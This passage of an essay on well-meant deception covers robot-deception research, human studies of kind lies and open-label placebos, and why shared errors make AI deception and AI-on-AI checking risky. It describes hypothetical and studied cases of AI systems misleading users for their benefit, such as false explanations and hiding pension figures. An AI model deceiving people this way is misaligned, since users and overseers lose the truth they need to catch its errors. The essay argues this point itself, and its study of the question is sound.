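Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) gives an evolutionary reason for the same distrust. He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would use power for everyone's good, and to use it for themselves once they had it. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If people tend to believe they would use power well whether or not it is true, then a person's sense that it is right to seize power is poor evidence that it is.

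Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule that sounds contradictory. People should not cheat their way to power for the good of the tribe, because refraining is better for the tribe. He still judges acts by their consequences, and he thinks consequentialism recommends this rule to people who know their judgement is biased. He also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerate the harm they do to others by benefiting themselves. They would need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen.

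Well-meant deception often suits the deceiver too. Anna avoided an awkward conversation and kept a calm client. A doctor who hides a prognosis doesn't have to watch her patient take it in. They may not have noticed this advantage, and Sidgwick found the same when he looked at why professions relax their rules. The more convenient a lie is, the less the liar should trust her own feeling that it is for the best.

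The same reasoning has less force when the liar stands to lose by lying, as when someone risks his own life by lying to a murderer at his door. The evolutionary story is also speculative, and it is mainly about power, so it doesn't show that people are biased about every kind of lie they tell. Yudkowsky does not think his rule settles every hard case. He thinks it would be evasive to refuse to answer a philosopher's imaginary dilemma on the ground that no human could be so sure of the facts.

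He also wouldn't recommend the rule to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates, because he regards the tendency to be corrupted by power as a biological adaptation that would not appear in a machine's code by itself. An estimator is well calibrated if things it gives a 90 per cent chance happen nine times in ten.

Good calibration would remove the bias, but Anna would still lack information. If she were perfectly calibrated but had never heard of the job offer, she might put the chance that she was wrong at 10 per cent. That estimate could be accurate, and Martin's case would still be among the 10 per cent in which she was wrong.

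### Machines that deceive for the user's benefit

Several researchers have argued that machines should be able to deceive people to help them. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin's 2013 paper on human-robot interaction, *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and Its Benefits in HRI*, distinguished deception that serves the robot's own goals from deception that benefits someone else. Shim and Arkin thought robots that work with people could make good use of deception that helps those people.

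Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell went further in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017). People constantly tell small falsehoods to smooth things over, and Isaac and Bridewell argued that a robot must be able to do the same to fit into human society. They held that we should judge a robot by its motive for saying something rather than by whether it is true. But Anna's motive was good, and inspecting it would not have revealed her mistake.

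Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, studied what people thought of well-meant deception by machines. They pointed out that a machine needs no malice to deceive. One of their earlier algorithms explained a robot's plan by updating the human's picture of the situation until the plan made sense, using only facts that the robot itself accepted. If a programmer relaxed that restriction, the robot could give a false explanation because it was shorter.

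They recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants imagined a search for victims in a building after an earthquake, carried out by two teammates. For 49 of them, the teammate was another human, and for 48 it was a robot. The other 50 judged how a robot behaved towards a human teammate. All of them considered three scenarios:

- The searcher falsely reports that an area is clear, so that the teammate will search somewhere else.
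- The teammate asks about the searcher's strange route. Several heaps of rubble explain it, but the searcher saves time by saying, falsely, that a particular door has no way through.
- The searcher has no key to a door, and blocks the teammate's path so that the teammate has to open it.

The participants rated on a five-point scale whether each act was fine. They then rated each act again, assuming the teammate would probably find out.

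Most answers were either for or against, with few in the middle. People judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, but they were more willing to mislead a robot. About 60 per cent of those with a robot teammate approved of the false explanation, and about the same share approved of blocking its path. Support for blocking the path fell when the teammate was likely to find out. Support for the false explanation also fell, except among people with a robot teammate. People were about equally divided over the false all-clear whether or not the teammate was likely to find out.

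The study records what a small group of people thought in 2018 about imaginary rescues, and the wording of the questions limits what it can show. The question about the blocked path asked whether it was fine to give "untrue information", though the searcher in that scenario had said nothing. The questions also stated that the deception worked, so respondents didn't have to consider whether the searcher might be wrong. If the teammate had heard tapping from the area a minute before the false all-clear, she would probably have decided it was only the building settling and moved on.

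Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge the difficulty, saying that whether a machine should keep the truth from people depends on how competent it is and how reliably it can predict the effects of its lies. Support for deception also fell when the teammate would find out. This would have worried Bok, because it suggests that some people approved of acts they would not have wanted to defend to the person they misled.

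Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a standard that leaves little room for kind lies by machines. Under it, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods" regardless of motive. These are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They considered a standard against harmful falsehoods instead, but noted that it could miss people who were harmed without realising they had been deceived. They also suggested that one kind of outside body could rule on disputed statements and another could certify whether a system is reliably truthful.

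Such a standard limits what a machine says but does not require it to reveal everything it knows. A machine with a good reason to withhold something can decline to answer. If it might say false things, for instance in a game or a training exercise, it can disclose that beforehand. The therapy robot that under-reports a patient's movements could tell him that it will not give him figures today, or he could agree at the start that some of its figures will be wrong. Either way, he would have less reason to trust the robot's figure over the pain in his shoulder and would be more likely to mention the pain to his therapist.

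If a machine declines to give a prognosis only when it is bad, patients will soon learn that a refusal means bad news. To prevent this, it would have to withhold some good prognoses too, which would frighten those patients needlessly. A rule against false statements, taken literally, would also permit Anna's ten-year chart, because every point on it was accurate.

Evans and colleagues are also wary of whoever would enforce the standard. Nobody knows everything, so any institution that rules on what is true will make mistakes, and governments or companies could use it for propaganda or censorship. Evans and colleagues would therefore let AI systems put forward unorthodox theories. They would also keep adjudicators from relying heavily on precedent, so that wrong rulings would be easier to reverse.

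## What studies of well-meant deception show

Anyone deciding whether to deceive a man for his own good has to predict how he would take the truth. According to the argument from error, she will often predict badly, and her deception will stop her from finding out. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing the effects people expect honesty to have with its actual effects. The second is harder to test, because it concerns what a deceiver would have learned by telling the truth. Some of the oldest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors long treated well-meant deception as routine.

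### Telling patients they have cancer

The BMJ editorial *Talking to patients about cancer* recalls that in 1672 the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth, but thought it might seriously harm medical practice and concluded that it would not catch on. Nearly three hundred years later, in 1961, Donald Oken surveyed physicians at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, and 90 per cent said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. According to CancerNetwork's *Communication paternalism shared decision making*, even doctors who did tell patients often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy".

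The doctors mostly said that experience had taught them to keep quiet. But their answers to other questions suggested that they had made up their minds beforehand, for emotional and personal reasons. CancerNetwork repeats one physician's story about a patient who seemed healthy until he learned that he had cancer, then lost interest in life, declined rapidly and died.

If a patient dies soon after being told he has cancer, his doctor could easily remember him for the rest of her career. But the cancer might have killed him just as quickly if he had known nothing, and a doctor who hardly ever tells patients has few others to compare him with. She also has no similar stories about the harm secrecy does, because if a patient who wasn't told dies puzzled and frightened, having put off visiting his brother until he felt better, she will probably blame the cancer.

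In 1977 Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to the medical staff of a university hospital, and 97 per cent of those who answered preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). Only 264 of the 699 staff replied, and doctors who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply preferred secrecy, more than a third of the staff would have preferred to tell, compared with about a tenth of Oken's doctors. Both surveys recorded what doctors said they preferred, which may differ from what they did.

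The doctors of 1977 also said clinical experience was the main influence on their policy, though they gave more weight to their training than Oken's doctors had. The two groups were therefore citing experience to support opposite policies, and unless patients or their circumstances had changed a great deal, it cannot have been a good guide for both. The later doctors also said they were less likely to change their minds or be swayed by research. This should worry a fallibilist even if she agrees with them, but they could at least hear from the patients they had told.

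The health lawyer George Annas cites a national survey that Louis Harris carried out in 1982 for a presidential commission on bioethics. In it, 96 per cent of Americans said they would want to know if they had cancer, and 85 per cent said they would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if their type of cancer usually killed people within a year.

Many doctors were still reluctant to say how long a patient was likely to live. When the survey described a patient with advanced lung cancer, only 13 per cent said they would give a straight statistical prognosis. Another 28 per cent would say that they couldn't tell, but would stress that most such patients live no longer than a year. The others were not necessarily deceiving anyone, since a doctor can openly decline to give a figure. But some doctors do mislead patients about prognosis. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer,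 2014) cites research by Iezzoni and colleagues, who found that over 55 per cent of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts warranted.

The Harris survey does not by itself prove that Oken's doctors had misjudged their patients. It was conducted twenty-one years later, and most respondents were presumably healthy and imagining an illness. They may also have come to expect the truth because doctors had started telling it.

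Circumstances also changed between the two surveys. Treatments for several cancers improved, so patients had more to decide and more reason to hope. A doctor also cannot easily give someone months of chemotherapy without explaining what it is for. American courts were increasingly requiring doctors to obtain informed consent, and *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) dates the focus on autonomy in American medical law and ethics to about 1970. Many doctors may therefore have been right both to conceal the diagnosis in 1961 and to reveal it in 1977.

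Better treatment can't be the whole explanation, though. A man with an incurable cancer in 1961 could still have used the truth to make a will, refuse an operation or see his brother. Oken's doctors probably underestimated how many of their patients would have wanted to do such things, but the surveys don't show the actual number.

A figure of 96 per cent doesn't justify telling everybody, either. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* found that Korean-American and Mexican-American participants were more likely than African-American and European-American ones to want the family to make medical decisions. The paper recommends asking each patient whether she wants to be told and decide for herself, or would prefer her family to handle it. This is good advice, because a doctor who guesses from a patient's surname will sometimes guess wrong, and the patient won't know there was a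 mistake to correct.

### Placebos given openly

Doctors have also deceived patients because they thought a treatment would not work otherwise. A placebo is a pill or other treatment with no active ingredient, and many people have believed that it helps only patients who think it is a real drug. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) cites a national survey in which few American internists and rheumatologists secretly gave patients inert pills, but about half prescribed medicines purely as placebos, believing that the medicines had no specific effect on the patient's condition.

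Deceiving a patient can also mislead people who treat him later. Suppose a doctor gives a man with back pain a vitamin and calls it a painkiller. It doesn't help, and a year later the man tells a surgeon that he has already tried painkillers. The surgeon has no reason to doubt him, and they start to discuss an operation.

Kaptchuk and colleagues tested whether placebos could help patients who knew they were taking them. They recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits. They randomly assigned 37 to receive placebos and 43 to receive no treatment, and both groups spent about the same amount of time with a friendly doctor or nurse. The bottle was labelled "placebo pills", and the staff explained that the pills contained no medication. They also told patients that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can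 respond automatically, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that it is important to take the pills faithfully.

After three weeks, 59 per cent of the placebo group reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of the untreated group. On a seven-point scale where 4 means no change, the placebo group averaged 5.0 and the untreated group 3.9. Most of the patients seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who said what they thought was in the pills, 22 named something like sugar or flour or said there was nothing in them, and only one thought they might be a test medication.

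The trial was small and short, and relied on patients' own reports of how they felt. Patients who knew they were getting a pill may have wanted to please the staff. Those who knew they were getting nothing may have felt let down, though 29 of the 38 who answered said they weren't disappointed. The advertisements had promised a "novel mind-body" study, which may have attracted people who were likely to respond. The most important limitation for the question of deception is that nobody received a placebo disguised as a drug. The honest placebo worked better than no treatment, but a deceptive one might have worked even better.

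*Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (Lembo, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the missing comparison. For six weeks, one group took pills they knew were placebos, another took placebos under double-blind conditions, where neither patients nor staff know who has the drug, and a third took no pills. According to *Open label honest placebos may work as well as double blind placebos* (2021), a report from ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, patients who knew they were taking placebos improved significantly more than those who took no pills, and there was no difference between the two placebo groups.

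This still isn't quite a comparison with deception, because patients in a double-blind trial know that they may be getting a placebo. A patient whose doctor assures him that he is taking a powerful new drug might do better than either group. Failure to find a difference also does not prove that the two treatments work equally well.

Researchers have since tested honest placebos on many other complaints. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants. They found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. The benefit was larger in patients (0.47) than in generally healthy volunteers (0.29). Two earlier reviews had estimated the benefit to patients at 0.88 and 0.72. Fendel and colleagues suggest that early trials may have been less rigorous,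 and that successful ones may have been published sooner.

The benefit was also mostly in how people said they felt. It averaged 0.39 on self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 on objective ones, such as physiological or behavioural measurements, where it was not statistically significant. Deceptive placebos have a similar weakness. In an analysis that Fendel and colleagues cite, they had an effect of 0.26 on patients' own ratings and 0.13 on observers' ratings, though the smaller effect was still statistically significant.

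Individual trials of honest placebos have had mixed results. The medical news site 2 Minute Medicine describes one with 30 children who had irritable bowel syndrome or similar pain. The children reported slightly less pain and took less pain medication while on honest placebos. In a trial of migraine prevention, Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine*, found that three months of honest placebos did not reduce the number of days with headaches, though patients reported less disability from pain and a better quality of life. Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge (2026), in *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress*, studied 134 students facing oral exams and reported that honest placebos lowered an objective measure, the amount of the stress hormone cortisol in the students' hair.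 One trial of healthy students is too little to rely on, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

An honest label also doesn't make everything else the doctor says accurate. Honest placebos seem to work best with a persuasive explanation. In the review, trials with one had an average effect of 0.38 and trials without one 0.11, though this difference could be due to chance. The usual explanation includes the claim that the placebo effect is powerful, but Kaptchuk and colleagues themselves cite an analysis of 202 trials that found, in general, little evidence that placebos meaningfully helped patients. A doctor who oversells the pill may still be misleading her patient. But he knows it is a placebo, so he can ask for something else if it doesn't help, and he won't wrongly tell a surgeon that he has tried painkillers.

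Placebos can work without deception for some complaints, at least by patients' own reports. Doctors who believed deception was necessary, and so never gave a placebo openly, could not have learned otherwise from their own practice.

### Expecting honesty to go badly

In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues summarise several studies of people's mistaken predictions about the effects of honesty, including one by Levine and Cohen (2018). They say that people tend to underestimate the benefits of telling the truth and overestimate the harm, both when giving feedback and in other settings. They attribute this to paternalistic beliefs and to differences in how the speaker and the listener see the situation.

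A manager might tell a trainee that her presentation was excellent because he thinks criticism would crush her. He remembers how much criticism once hurt him and forgets that he also learned from it. If he had told her that she spoke too fast, she would have been embarrassed for an hour and spoken more slowly the next time.

In *Paternalistic lies*, by Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, participants who thought that liars had misjudged their wishes may have thought so only because they resented the lies. But their view is more persuasive alongside studies in which speakers misjudged the effects of honesty.

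The direction of the manager's mistakes matters as well as their number. If he were too gloomy about half his trainees and too cheerful about the rest, he would sometimes lie and sometimes be blunt when he shouldn't, but if he is usually too gloomy, he will lie too often. This supports Bok's claim that liars overrate the good their lies do. Still, some of the people he spares really would have been crushed. Findings about feedback also may not apply to news of a fatal illness, where the distress is much greater and the listener can't do better next time.

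A kind lie can also make the listener's predictions less accurate. In *The Consequences of Dishonesty*, Wiltermuth, Newman and Raj describe a would-be entrepreneur who asks people she knows about her business idea. They sound more favourable than they feel, which makes her more likely to start the business. Each may think one encouraging remark can do no harm, but if six people think so, she hears six favourable opinions that none of them holds. This example is an illustration, not an experiment. The paper also reports that kind lies can make people trust the liar more, so her friends may earn her trust while misleading her.

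In *Artful Paltering* (2016), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied people who mislead others with true statements, as Anna did. In one example, very close to hers, a negotiator who expects flat sales next year answers a question about them by saying that sales have grown consistently for ten years. In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 per cent said they misled people this way in at least some of their negotiations. About a third thought they were being honest when they did it, while only 5 per cent said the same of outright lies.

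People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge their own conduct less harshly than the people they mislead do. In one experiment, 130 people imagined selling a car by mentioning how well it drove and leaving out that it had twice failed to start. They rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7. Another 128 people imagined buying the car and then discovering the truth, and they rated the seller's ethics at 2.49. The gap was wider when people negotiated online over a piece of land. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning what the buyers had known.

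Rogers and colleagues conclude that palterers fail to anticipate how badly others will think of them. This is plausible, but these experiments compared the two sides' ratings and did not ask palterers to predict the other side's. The palterers were also trying to make money. A kind motive might make the listener more forgiving, but it would also make it easier for the palterer to think well of herself. Anna could tell herself that everything she said was true and that she said it for Martin's sake.

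### When people approve of a lie

Many people think that well-meant lies can be right, and they may have good reasons. Levine and Schweitzer tested this with a game. A sender learned a number and reported it, truthfully or not, to a receiver, who then chose a number. If the receiver chose correctly, the sender got $2 and the receiver got nothing. If the receiver chose wrongly, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver got $1. A lie would therefore probably cost the sender 25 cents and earn the receiver a dollar.

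In one experiment, 196 people each judged a sender who had either lied or told the truth. On a seven-point scale of moral character, they rated the liars 5.03 and the truth-tellers 4.30. But people still judged lying itself negatively. In another experiment, when a lie made no difference to the receiver, participants rated liars 3.62 and truth-tellers 4.64.

In this game, a sender who wants to help can hardly misjudge what the receiver wants, because nearly everyone would rather have a dollar than nothing. The judges could also see the payments. Anna had no comparable information about what Martin wanted. People evidently value kindness when they know that a lie is kind, but they could also believe, without contradiction, that liars are often wrong about whether their lies are kind.

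In a further experiment, a computer sometimes reversed the sender's message, so that a lie meant to help the receiver didn't help. People judged the sender the same either way. If they judge real liars like this, a well-meaning liar may get little blame when her lie turns out badly, and so have less reason to check whether it did. But the lies in the game failed only by chance. People might be harsher on a sender who had carelessly misread the payments, which the experiment didn't test.

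Levine (2022) asked when people think deception is right. As Jensen and colleagues report, most people approve of it when it prevents unnecessary harm, whether they take the role of the deceiver, the deceived person or an onlooker. They consider harm unnecessary when the truth would hurt immediately and be of little use later. In one study, observers judged whether lying or telling the truth was more ethical in four kinds of case.

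| Effect of the truth | Preferred the truth | Preferred lying |
|---|---|---|
| Hurts now, useful later | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| Hurts now, little use later | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Hurts little, useful later | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| Hurts little, little use later | 81.0% | 19.0% |

Only one of the four cases had a majority in favor of lying, and even there a third of people disagreed. The argument from error is also weak in that case, because someone who can do nothing with the truth can seldom use it to correct a mistake. The police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly are probably an example of this case.

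Levine's more specific conditions fit less well. People accepted deception when there was no time left to act on the truth. A speaker who asks how her dress looks just before she walks on stage can't change it, so she loses little if a friend lies. They also accepted it when someone was in shock or grief. But shock passes, and a man who can't use the news on Monday may need it by Thursday, so this is a reason to delay the truth rather than hide it for good. People also accepted deceiving someone who was drunk or had dementia. Such a person may be unable to use the truth about one thing but still know something important about another. A drunk man, for example, may know which pills he took.

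The observers in the study also knew which kind of case they were judging, while a real deceiver has to work it out. Anna would have put Martin in the second row of the table because she thought the news would only frighten him. But he belonged in the first row, where almost nine in ten people favour the truth, because his employer was waiting for an answer. So she could agree with Levine's participants about when lying is right and still deceive him in a case where most of them would have favoured the truth.

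People seem to be aware of this danger. In a series of experiments, Jensen and colleagues compared speakers who simply told the truth with speakers who first found out how the truth would affect the listener, and so could tell kind lies and avoid cruel truths. Participants still trusted the speakers who simply told the truth more and thought them more ethical. This preference weakened when participants could be certain that finding out would not lead to a harmful lie. Jensen and colleagues conclude that people care more about preventing harmful lies than about allowing helpful ones. They note that even a well-meaning speaker may be biased about whether the listener could learn from the truth.

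This shouldn't stop a doctor from asking a patient how much he wants to know before she tells him anything. He would know she was asking, so he could correct her if she misunderstood.

Huppert and colleagues (2023), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that people are more likely to take an absolute stance against lying in public than in private, and that audiences trust them more for it. What people say in public may therefore be stricter than what they believe, which complicates Bok's advice to discuss a practice openly. A group might condemn the officers' lie to the widow even if most of its members would have told it themselves. An anonymous vote after the discussion might reflect their views more accurately.

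### Whether deception kept the mistakes alive

There is good evidence that people often overestimate the harm honesty will cause, but much less evidence that deceiving others sustains this mistake. It might persist for other reasons, such as when someone who dreads awkward conversations avoids them and so learns no more about how they go than a liar does.

People also get plenty of practice at honesty in ordinary life. Wiltermuth and colleagues report that people lie in up to a fifth of their interactions, but that most of what they say is true. If telling the truth corrected people's fears about it, one might expect most adults to have lost those fears long ago. This is a serious difficulty for the view that deception is mainly to blame for them. A possible reply is that people tell the truth when they expect it to go well and lie when they expect it to go badly, so they have the least experience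 of telling the truths they fear most. This may have been true of Oken's doctors, but that is a guess.

One experiment by Rogers and colleagues shows how little warning a deceived person gives. Eighty students played the owner of a piece of land, and each met a trained buyer who secretly planned to develop it commercially, which made it much more valuable. When the students asked about this, some buyers admitted it, some lied, and others said, truthfully, that they had only ever developed residential property. Almost all the students who heard the truth understood the buyer's plan, but only 8 per cent of those who heard the misleading truth did. On average, the students misled this way were willing to accept about $7 million less for the land. Yet they trusted the buyer as much as the other students did, and were about as willing to deal with him again. Their trust fell sharply only after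 the researchers revealed the plan.

A buyer who judged by how the students treated him would have concluded that he had done no damage. The argument from error predicts this. But the buyers were following instructions, the deception was soon over, and nobody measured whether the students' trust made the buyers think better of what they had done.

The history of cancer diagnoses only partly fits the argument. Doctors had hidden these diagnoses from patients for generations, but between 1961 and 1977 a large majority for secrecy seems to have become a large majority for telling patients, so the deception did not stop doctors from ever changing their minds. The pressure to change may have come mainly from courts, medical schools and new treatments, which would fit the claim that deceived patients could do little to correct their doctors. But we cannot know whether doctors would have changed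 their minds sooner if they had been honest with patients in the 1950s.

Researchers could test the claim by following deceivers over time. They might ask a hundred new managers to predict how each trainee would take criticism. For the next few months, half the managers would give their real opinions of the trainees' work, and the other half would praise it regardless of quality. All of them would then predict again. An ethics committee would want the trainees to agree beforehand that some of the praise might be false, which would make them a little suspicious of all of it. If deception stops managers from correcting their misjudgements, the honest managers' predictions should improve more. If both groups improved equally, or neither did, something else would be causing the misjudgements to persist, and telling the truth would do less to correct them than the argument from error supposes.

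## Why shared and repeated mistakes matter more for AI systems

A manager who wrongly thinks that criticism will crush his trainees can mislead only the people he manages. Another manager may be blunter, find that her trainees cope well, and tell him so. But companies now offer the same language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to millions of people. If the model makes the manager's mistake, it may mislead all of them, and there may be nobody giving blunter feedback whose results would reveal the mistake.

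### Random, systematic and correlated errors

Suppose a nurse takes patients' temperatures. If she sometimes misreads a digit, her errors are random, varying from patient to patient with no common cause. If her thermometer reads a degree too low, her error is systematic, because one lasting cause pushes every reading in the same direction. If all the hospital's thermometers came from the same faulty batch, different nurses will make correlated errors, tending to go wrong on the same patients and in the same direction. A second nurse who checks the first one's reading with another of these thermometers will then get the same wrong answer.

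A patient who insists that he feels feverish can expose a nurse's misreading or a faulty thermometer. Correcting the misreading helps only him, but if his complaint leads somebody to test the thermometer, it also helps every patient after him.

A language model's responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. When a company runs ten thousand copies of a model, they all have the same weights. If training has left the model with an exaggerated estimate of how often people near retirement sell their investments in a panic, every copy will have that estimate, and it will affect the answer whenever someone like Martin asks how his pension fund is doing.

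The copies won't all behave the same way. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and a client's phrasing or a company's instructions can change the answer. If Martin asked the same question ten times, a model might mislead him seven times and tell him the truth three times. So some of a model's errors are random, and asking again can reveal them.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, draw a similar distinction for the training process. They ask how likely several models trained on the same data are to all misjudge the same person. Training another model may help if the first misjudged her because of chance events during training, but it will help very little if the data contained nobody like her. Suppose one good job applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career history. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has about a 37 per cent chance of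 including nobody with that history, and every model that learns from such a sample may reject her. With 3,000 past applicants, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Copies of a single model have even more in common than the models Cohen and colleagues describe, because they share one training run as well as the data.

### A thousand decisions

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. Anthropic says that because many people do send similar messages, Claude's choice of response is more like a policy than an individual decision. The same exercise helps show how much harm a deception can do. The following example and its numbers are invented. Unlike the earlier model of Martin's pension, it follows a long series of decisions.

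Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions one after another, each about a different person. If its errors are random, 100 of the decisions are wrong and have nothing in common. If its errors are systematic, there is a 10 per cent chance that a single flaw makes all 1,000 wrong, and otherwise they are all right. The expected number of errors is 100 in both cases.

Now suppose the system tells each person what it is deciding and why. Anyone facing a wrong decision has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it. In the random case, people stop about 5 of the 100 wrong decisions. Reporting those mistakes doesn't prevent the other 95 or so, because each mistake had its own cause.

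In the systematic case, the first report leads the developer to find the flaw and fix it everywhere. If there is a flaw, 19 wrong decisions go through on average before somebody stops one. The chance of a flaw is one in ten, so the expected number of wrong decisions that go through is 1.9.

If the system deceives everyone so that nobody can object, the expected number of errors returns to 100 in both cases. The deception adds 5 errors in the random case and about 98 in the systematic one.

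More generally, if people catch each error with probability c in the systematic case, the i-th decision is an uncaught error with probability 0.1 × (1 − c)^i. Adding these probabilities up over all 1,000 decisions gives the last column of the table.

| Chance of catching each error | Expected errors, random case | Expected errors, systematic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 63.2 |
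| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 95 | 1.9 |

People don't have to be good at catching mistakes for their objections to help. Even if only one person in a thousand would notice the flaw, letting people object prevents more than a third of the expected errors.

The example assumes that the developer acts on the first report, that the fix works and breaks nothing else, and that nobody complains about a correct decision. It also assumes that one person's failure to notice the flaw doesn't make the next person's failure more likely. Relaxing some of these assumptions still leaves the expected number of errors far below 95. If the developer waits for ten reports, the expected number rises from 1.9 to 19. If the system makes another 200 decisions between the first report and the fix, it rises to about 21.

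But if the system makes all 1,000 decisions at once, the first report comes too late to help anyone else. People can still stop the decisions about themselves, so the expected number of errors is 95, the same as in the random case. It is also 95 if the developer ignores the reports. The timing problem is a serious limitation because ten thousand copies of a model could make 1,000 decisions in a few seconds. A cautious developer could have the system make decisions in batches of 100 and wait for complaints after each batch, which would reduce the expected number of errors to about 10.

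False alarms would also waste some effort, though the developer can investigate a complaint and then leave the system unchanged. A complaint doesn't show whether its cause is random or systematic, but the developer can find out by running the same case through the model again, changing a detail each time. Anna's manager could not do this with Anna, because she would remember the first time.

### When the flaw is what leads to the deception

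The model's overestimate of panic does more harm than an ordinary wrong belief because, as with Anna, it also leads the model to hide evidence that the estimate is wrong.

A thousand human advisers would probably disagree about whether clients panic at bad news. Some would show their clients the figures, and most of those clients might take the news well. An adviser who had been showing people ten-year charts instead could hear about this at a conference and begin to doubt her policy. If one model advises all of those clients and misleads every one of them, nobody will be able to compare clients who saw the figures with clients who didn't.

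On the other hand, it is hard to keep a secret from so many people. If each of 1,000 deceived clients independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding out, at least one almost certainly will, and could then warn the rest. This gives some protection against a crude lie, such as a false figure that anyone can look up. It gives less protection against an accurate chart that shows the wrong years, because a client may later see the figures for the right years without realising that anyone steered him away from them. He may also find out too late to accept the job.

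### Whether another AI system could do the checking

A second AI model can catch the first one's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. A developer who accepts the argument so far might still propose having a second model review the first one's decision to mislead Martin, so that he stays calm. Developers already use language models to grade the work of other models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard,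 where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models on the Helm leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two models. A developer that buys a competitor's model to check its own may therefore get less independence than it expects.

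Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who misremember a date, for example, often give the same wrong one. A leaderboard's official answer may also be wrong. Good models will then agree on the right answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared mistake, which could explain part of the agreement among the most accurate models.

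Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers to mark the others. This overrated models less accurate than the marking model, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marking model gave the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong. A model used as a checker would likewise let through mistakes it shared and object to good decisions it could not have made itself.

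A second opinion may not help if it also comes from a language model. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, and competent employers should agree about them, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure mistakes alone.

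Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. One such measure is:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here "agreement" means the two models are both right or both wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect agreement.

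*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the official solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

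Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and the trend may not have continued. If it has, the checkers will share more of the mistakes that remain. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two were less alike. Developers who want a useful checker could therefore look for one that makes different mistakes from the model it checks, even if it makes slightly more.

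### Three models that forecast alike

Deciding whether to deceive somebody depends on a prediction, unlike answering leaderboard questions, which have official answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. It would be 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall exactly together.

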